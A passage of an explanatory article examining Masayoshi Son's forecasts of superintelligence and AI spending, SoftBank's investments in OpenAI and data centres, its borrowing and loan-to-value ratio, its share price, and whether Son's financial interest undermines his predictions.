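Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $416 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, up from $251 billion in 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. They expect to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald counts more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone. Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon's total for 2025 includes almost $40 billion for its retail business, and Epoch AI notes that the companies do not disclose the exact share that goes to AI. Patel estimates AI spending across the whole industry at a little over $1 trillion for 2026.

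Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' annual spending will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027. If it then stayed at that level, their total since the start of 2025 would pass $9 trillion near the end of 2034, almost exactly on Son's schedule. Patel expects spending to reach that total much sooner. His firm's model projects about $11 trillion of spending between 2024 and 2029, more than $5 trillion of it on credit.

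Revenue is growing fast but is still far below capital expenditure. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take in hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, when capital expenditure will be around $2 trillion.

### Five trillion a year

Son has since raised his numbers. At an FII event in Tokyo in December 2025, he said that AI would create 10 per cent of world output within ten years, or $20 trillion a year, and that a $10 trillion investment would therefore be recovered in half a year, according to Kim's *'AI bubble' theory dismissed by Masayoshi Son*. That 10 per cent is twice the share he conceded to critics in Riyadh, and he again treated the value AI creates as money that investors recover.

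In July 2026 he doubled it again, telling a business audience in Tokyo that AI would account for about 20 per cent of world output in 2040 and would need almost $5 trillion of investment a year (Ono, 2026, *'Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward'*). He also predicted that AI data centres would need 3 terawatts of generating capacity by 2040. He showed no calculation for any of these figures, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*.

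This time Son did address revenue, saying that if AI revenue made up 20 per cent of world output, the spending would be "a rounding error". At the IMF's growth rate, world output in 2040 would be about $240 trillion and AI's share $48 trillion, so $5 trillion would be roughly a tenth of revenue and easily affordable. The argument depends on AI reaching that 20 per cent share, and he gave no reason to expect it.

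Son again overstated the power comparison, putting 3 terawatts at 1.8 times the world's current power consumption. A constant 3 terawatts would use about 26,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and the world already generates more than 30,000.

His two July figures are also hard to reconcile. To reach 3 terawatts by the end of 2040, the industry would have to add more than 200 gigawatts a year from 2027 on. Spending $5 trillion a year would allow about $24 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the price he implied in Riyadh and about half of Foxconn's. Patel estimates that even 100 gigawatts a year would cost $7 to 10 trillion, including buildings and power plants. Unless a gigawatt becomes much cheaper, $5 trillion a year is too little to reach 3 terawatts, even without the cost of replacing chips.

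## What did SoftBank stand to gain, and how were the forecasts received?

When Son spoke in October 2024, most of SoftBank's value already depended on demand for AI, so he stood to gain if investors shared his view of the future. The first reports of his Riyadh session included little criticism. Sharper criticism came two years later, after he had borrowed heavily to act on his forecast, and it concerned SoftBank's debts more than the dates he had predicted.

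### SoftBank's position in October 2024

Son judges SoftBank by its net asset value (NAV), the value of its shareholdings minus its net debt. In his June 2024 message, he put NAV at ¥34 trillion, up from ¥14 trillion fifteen months earlier, and attributed the rise to the share price of Arm, a chip designer SoftBank had bought for ¥3.3 trillion. He now counted ¥24.6 trillion of returns on Arm, almost all in shares SoftBank still held, so Arm made up more than half of SoftBank's assets.

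OpenAI hardly mattered to SoftBank financially at that point. Bloomberg reported that SoftBank had just put $500 million into a funding round that valued OpenAI at $157 billion. The investment bought about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI and equalled roughly 0.2 per cent of SoftBank's net asset value.

Son had also missed most of Nvidia's rise because his Vision Fund sold its stake in 2019. *From Jack Ma to Robot Ma* (Singh, 2026) mentions that sale alongside his backing of WeWork. SoftBank later bought Nvidia shares again and sold them all in October 2025 for $5.83 billion, part of it meant for OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). It is unclear whether SoftBank owned any Nvidia shares when Son called the company undervalued.

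SoftBank did not have the cash for the larger sum reported for Son's "next big move", hundreds of billions of dollars. The whole group held about ¥4.5 trillion (some $31 billion) in cash at the end of September 2024, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q2 2025 earnings summary*.

Some of Son's listeners in Riyadh were past or possible future backers. Semafor reported that the Saudi sovereign wealth fund had backed the first Vision Fund, and that its company Alat, SoftBank's partner in the planned robot factory, intended to invest $100 billion in chips, AI and other technology by 2030.

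### Why own everything?

Son's plan follows fairly directly from his forecast. A superintelligence needs chips, data centres and electricity, and he wrote in June 2024 that power shortages "could prove to be the biggest bottleneck". It also needs robots for physical work. An investor who is confident of the date can buy these things before demand rises, and has to start early because power stations take years to build. The investor then gets paid for supplying them whichever developer wins, and a stake in a leading developer adds a share of what the superintelligence earns.

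Son did not mention OpenAI in his June 2024 message, and he stressed that no company could build ASI alone. By June 2026, he was calling OpenAI his key partner and describing AI models, chips, infrastructure and robots as the "four corners" of ASI. He took the image from the board game Othello, where a player who holds the corners can turn a losing position around.

The comparison makes the plan look better than it is. An Othello player who takes a corner keeps it for the rest of the game, but a company that leads in AI models can lose its lead within months. The plan also offers little protection if Son is wrong, because a slump in AI would hurt all four businesses at once.

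### Where the money went

In January 2025, SoftBank, OpenAI and their partners announced Stargate, a plan to build AI data centres in the United States. They aimed to spend $500 billion over four years, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2025 earnings summary*.

SoftBank's investment in OpenAI grew about 130-fold. In February 2026, SoftBank promised another $30 billion, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. It paid in three instalments. The last, on 1 October, brought its total investment to $64.6 billion for about 13 per cent of OpenAI, according to 日本時事新聞's *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026), an account of SoftBank's November results.

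In March 2026, SoftBank announced 10 gigawatts of power generation and a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. Singh (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that OpenAI is to lease eight gigawatts of the site for 20 years. The 5-gigawatt French project followed in May. SoftBank also agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering company ABB for $5.4 billion, in a deal due to close by the end of 2026. In September it bought DigitalBridge, an American firm that invests in data centres, for $3.1 billion.

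By the end of September a SoftBank subsidiary had paid $9.5 billion towards power equipment for American data centres. It then changed its plans and lost $3.7 billion, most of it in deposits that the suppliers would not refund. In return, SoftBank got the right to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on future equipment, under certain conditions. It attributed none of the loss to the Ohio site.

SoftBank usually pays for large investments with a bridge loan, a short-term loan that it later replaces with longer-term financing. For OpenAI, it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan in March 2026, drew $30 billion and repaid that amount by mid-September. It replaced part of the bridge loan with an $11.87 billion two-year loan from about 20 banks (Business Standard, *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*, 2026). SoftBank also raised $7.35 billion through a contract on its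 Intel shares and borrowed $5 billion against its Arm shares.

SoftBank funded the October instalment by selling foreign-currency bonds worth ¥1.76 trillion, its largest simultaneous offering, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Expands AI Investments With 1.76 Trillion Yen Bond Issue*. These were junk bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower riskier. At $11.1 billion, the sale was the largest of its kind by any company, according to Business Standard's *SoftBank Group's market value halves from its peak as AI fears grow* (2026).

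Singh explains that under a $10 billion loan from August, SoftBank may have to put up more cash or repay early if the value of its OpenAI shares falls far enough, even though it did not pledge them. If OpenAI ran into trouble, SoftBank could face a demand for cash while its largest private investment was losing value and its main Ohio tenant was struggling to pay rent.

The cost already shows in SoftBank's accounts, with a loss of ¥768 billion between April and September 2026, after a profit of ¥2.9 trillion in the same months of 2025. Its financing costs more than doubled, to ¥791 billion. Kageyama (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, that SoftBank lost ¥1.1 trillion in the September quarter alone.

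### Is SoftBank within its debt limit?

In June 2024 Son promised to keep SoftBank's net debt below 25 per cent of the value of its holdings in normal markets. SoftBank calls this ratio loan-to-value (LTV). Its finance chief repeats the promise in SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* and gives 35 per cent as the ceiling in extraordinary circumstances. SoftBank has kept to the limit on every date with available figures.

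| End of | LTV | NAV |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | under 12.5% | – |
| December 2024 | 12.9% | – |
| March 2025 | 18.0% | – |
| March 2026 | 17.0% | ¥40.1 trillion |
| June 2026 | 13.0% | ¥72.3 trillion |
| September 2026 | 15.9% | ¥59.8 trillion |

The September figure is from just before the last $10 billion payment to OpenAI, which by itself would raise the ratio to nearly 18 per cent. Starting from 15.9 per cent and with no new borrowing, SoftBank would reach its normal limit if its holdings lost about 36 per cent of their value, and its ceiling if they lost 55 per cent. The holdings shrank by about 14 per cent between June and September.

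SoftBank calculates the ratio in a way that makes the company look safer. According to SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026), it subtracts loans backed by its Arm and SoftBank Corp. shares from both its debt and its holdings. Adding back those loans and a similar contract on T-Mobile shares raises June's ratio from 13.0 per cent to about 17.7 per cent. SoftBank also plans to finance data centres and power plants with loans that lenders can recover only from the project itself, and it leaves these out of the ratio. Leaving them out is reasonable in terms of legal liability, but SoftBank could still lose everything it had put into a failed project.

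SoftBank only partly controls its loan-to-value ratio, although its finance chief writes that the ratio is "something we can directly control". The company decides how much to borrow, but the stock market sets the value of Arm, which made up 60 per cent of SoftBank's holdings in June 2026.

### The reception in October 2024

Bloomberg and Semafor reported Son's remarks the same day and quoted no critics. Most of the challenge in Riyadh came from Quest, who asked about misuse, overpriced shares and Son's own finances. Techzine and Vulcan Post were more sceptical, but mainly about who could afford $9 trillion and whether Nvidia could keep its profits.

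Others disputed such forecasts that year without addressing Son. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in October that human-level AI could be a decade away. Jim Covello, head of equity research at Goldman Sachs, had asked in June what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve to justify the trillion dollars that companies were about to spend on it.

When Son granted "the most negative critics" their 5 per cent in Riyadh, he may have had the economist Daron Acemoglu in mind. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over just under 5 per cent of tasks within ten years, a figure that was in the news that month. But he expected this to raise total output by only about 1 per cent, because automating a task saves only part of its cost. If Son meant Acemoglu, he conceded much less than he seemed to, since his payback calculation depends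 on AI being worth 5 per cent of output.

### How investors priced SoftBank

Investors were enthusiastic in the first half of 2026. SoftBank reported a profit of ¥5.0 trillion for the year to March, the highest ever for a Japanese company. Its shares reached a record high on 2 June, and it briefly overtook Toyota as Japan's most valuable company.

Even then, investors valued SoftBank at half its net asset value (NAV) by Son's own figures, which put NAV at ¥74 trillion and market value at ¥37 trillion on 23 June. He told shareholders that the share price did not yet fully reflect the holdings, and set a target of ¥1 quadrillion for NAV in 2042. To reach that target, NAV would have to grow by nearly 18 per cent a year for 16 years.

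A week later, at the end of June, the gap was even wider. After subtracting all the net debt in SoftBank's NAV calculation, its Arm shares were worth ¥39 trillion, while the market valued the entire company at ¥34 trillion. Taken literally, these figures mean that investors valued the OpenAI stake and everything else at less than nothing. Investors may have doubted the superintelligence forecast, but there are other possible reasons. Investment holding companies often trade below the value of their assets, and SoftBank's NAV leaves out tax. SoftBank also owns nearly nine-tenths of Arm, so trading in the small remainder sets the share price, and SoftBank could not get that price for its whole stake.

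By 22 October SoftBank's shares had fallen 50 per cent from their June peak, leaving the company worth ¥24.7 trillion. The trigger was a fall in the bonds of CoreWeave, an American cloud company, to levels that suggest a risk of default. The cost of insuring SoftBank's debt rose to its highest in nearly four years. Kazuyuki Muramatsu of Nagomi Capital told Bloomberg, in a report run by Business Standard, that SoftBank's "vulnerability stands out" because of its heavy borrowing and rising interest costs. OpenAI also faced cheaper Chinese rivals with comparable models. SoftBank's shares jumped nearly 14 per cent on 10 November, before the results came out, but were still down about a third over the year, Kageyama noted.

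None of this is strong evidence against the forecast itself. SoftBank could be ruined even if superintelligence arrives before 2035, because its loans could come due first or another company could build the technology.

### Does Son's interest discredit his forecasts?

An obvious reason to doubt Son's forecasts is that he profits when others believe them. In June 2026 a 1 per cent rise in Arm's share price added more than $3 billion to SoftBank's assets, and higher assets let it borrow more. His judgement has also failed badly before. He backed WeWork until it collapsed, which cost SoftBank more than $10 billion.

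Son's defenders can answer that he has staked his company on the forecast. That is good evidence that he believes it, since an executive who only wanted to talk up his shares would hardly have put $64.6 billion into one private company. But he could still be wrong, and the bet gives him even more reason to keep others believing in the forecast. SoftBank's lenders, who include small investors in Japan, also bear some of the risk.

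Son has made some very successful investments. He turned $20 million in Alibaba into tens of billions, according to Singh. Critics thought he had overpaid for Arm, but by June 2024 he had made ten times SoftBank's money on it. However, he had agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia in 2020, and SoftBank kept its best asset only because regulators opposed the sale. Son wrote in 2024 that, given the choice, he would now take Arm over Nvidia "in a heartbeat".

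An investor's record is a poor guide to how well he predicts dates. He can be wrong most of the time and still grow rich, because one investment as successful as Alibaba makes up for many losses. One spectacular success doesn't make up for a forecaster's wrong dates in the same way.

People with much less to gain than Son gave similar dates, which is the best reply to the objection. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. That year he estimated, without much confidence, that AI would surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, gave the same range. That means between 2028 and 2043, and Son's date for superintelligence, 2035, is near the middle.

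Both men were warning about such AI rather than selling it, so someone could arrive at a date like Son's without a financial motive. But their estimates were for AI that surpasses people by any margin, so they don't support his factor of 10,000.

### The bubble

Son has answered critics who see an AI bubble in much the same way since Riyadh, where he pointed to the internet's growth after the dot-com crash. "Some people say there is an AI bubble. I disagree," he wrote in June 2026. He argued that people had also called the internet a fad or overvalued before Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew and reshaped whole industries, and that anyone who could travel back in time would buy their shares.

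The comparison supports his view of the technology better than his view of the price. The internet changed the world, but there was still a bubble in internet shares. Amazon lost more than 90 per cent of its value in the crash, and Google was not yet on the stock market. Someone who bought Microsoft at its December 1999 peak had to wait until 2016 for the share price to recover, and an investor who had bought with a two-year loan could not have waited that long.
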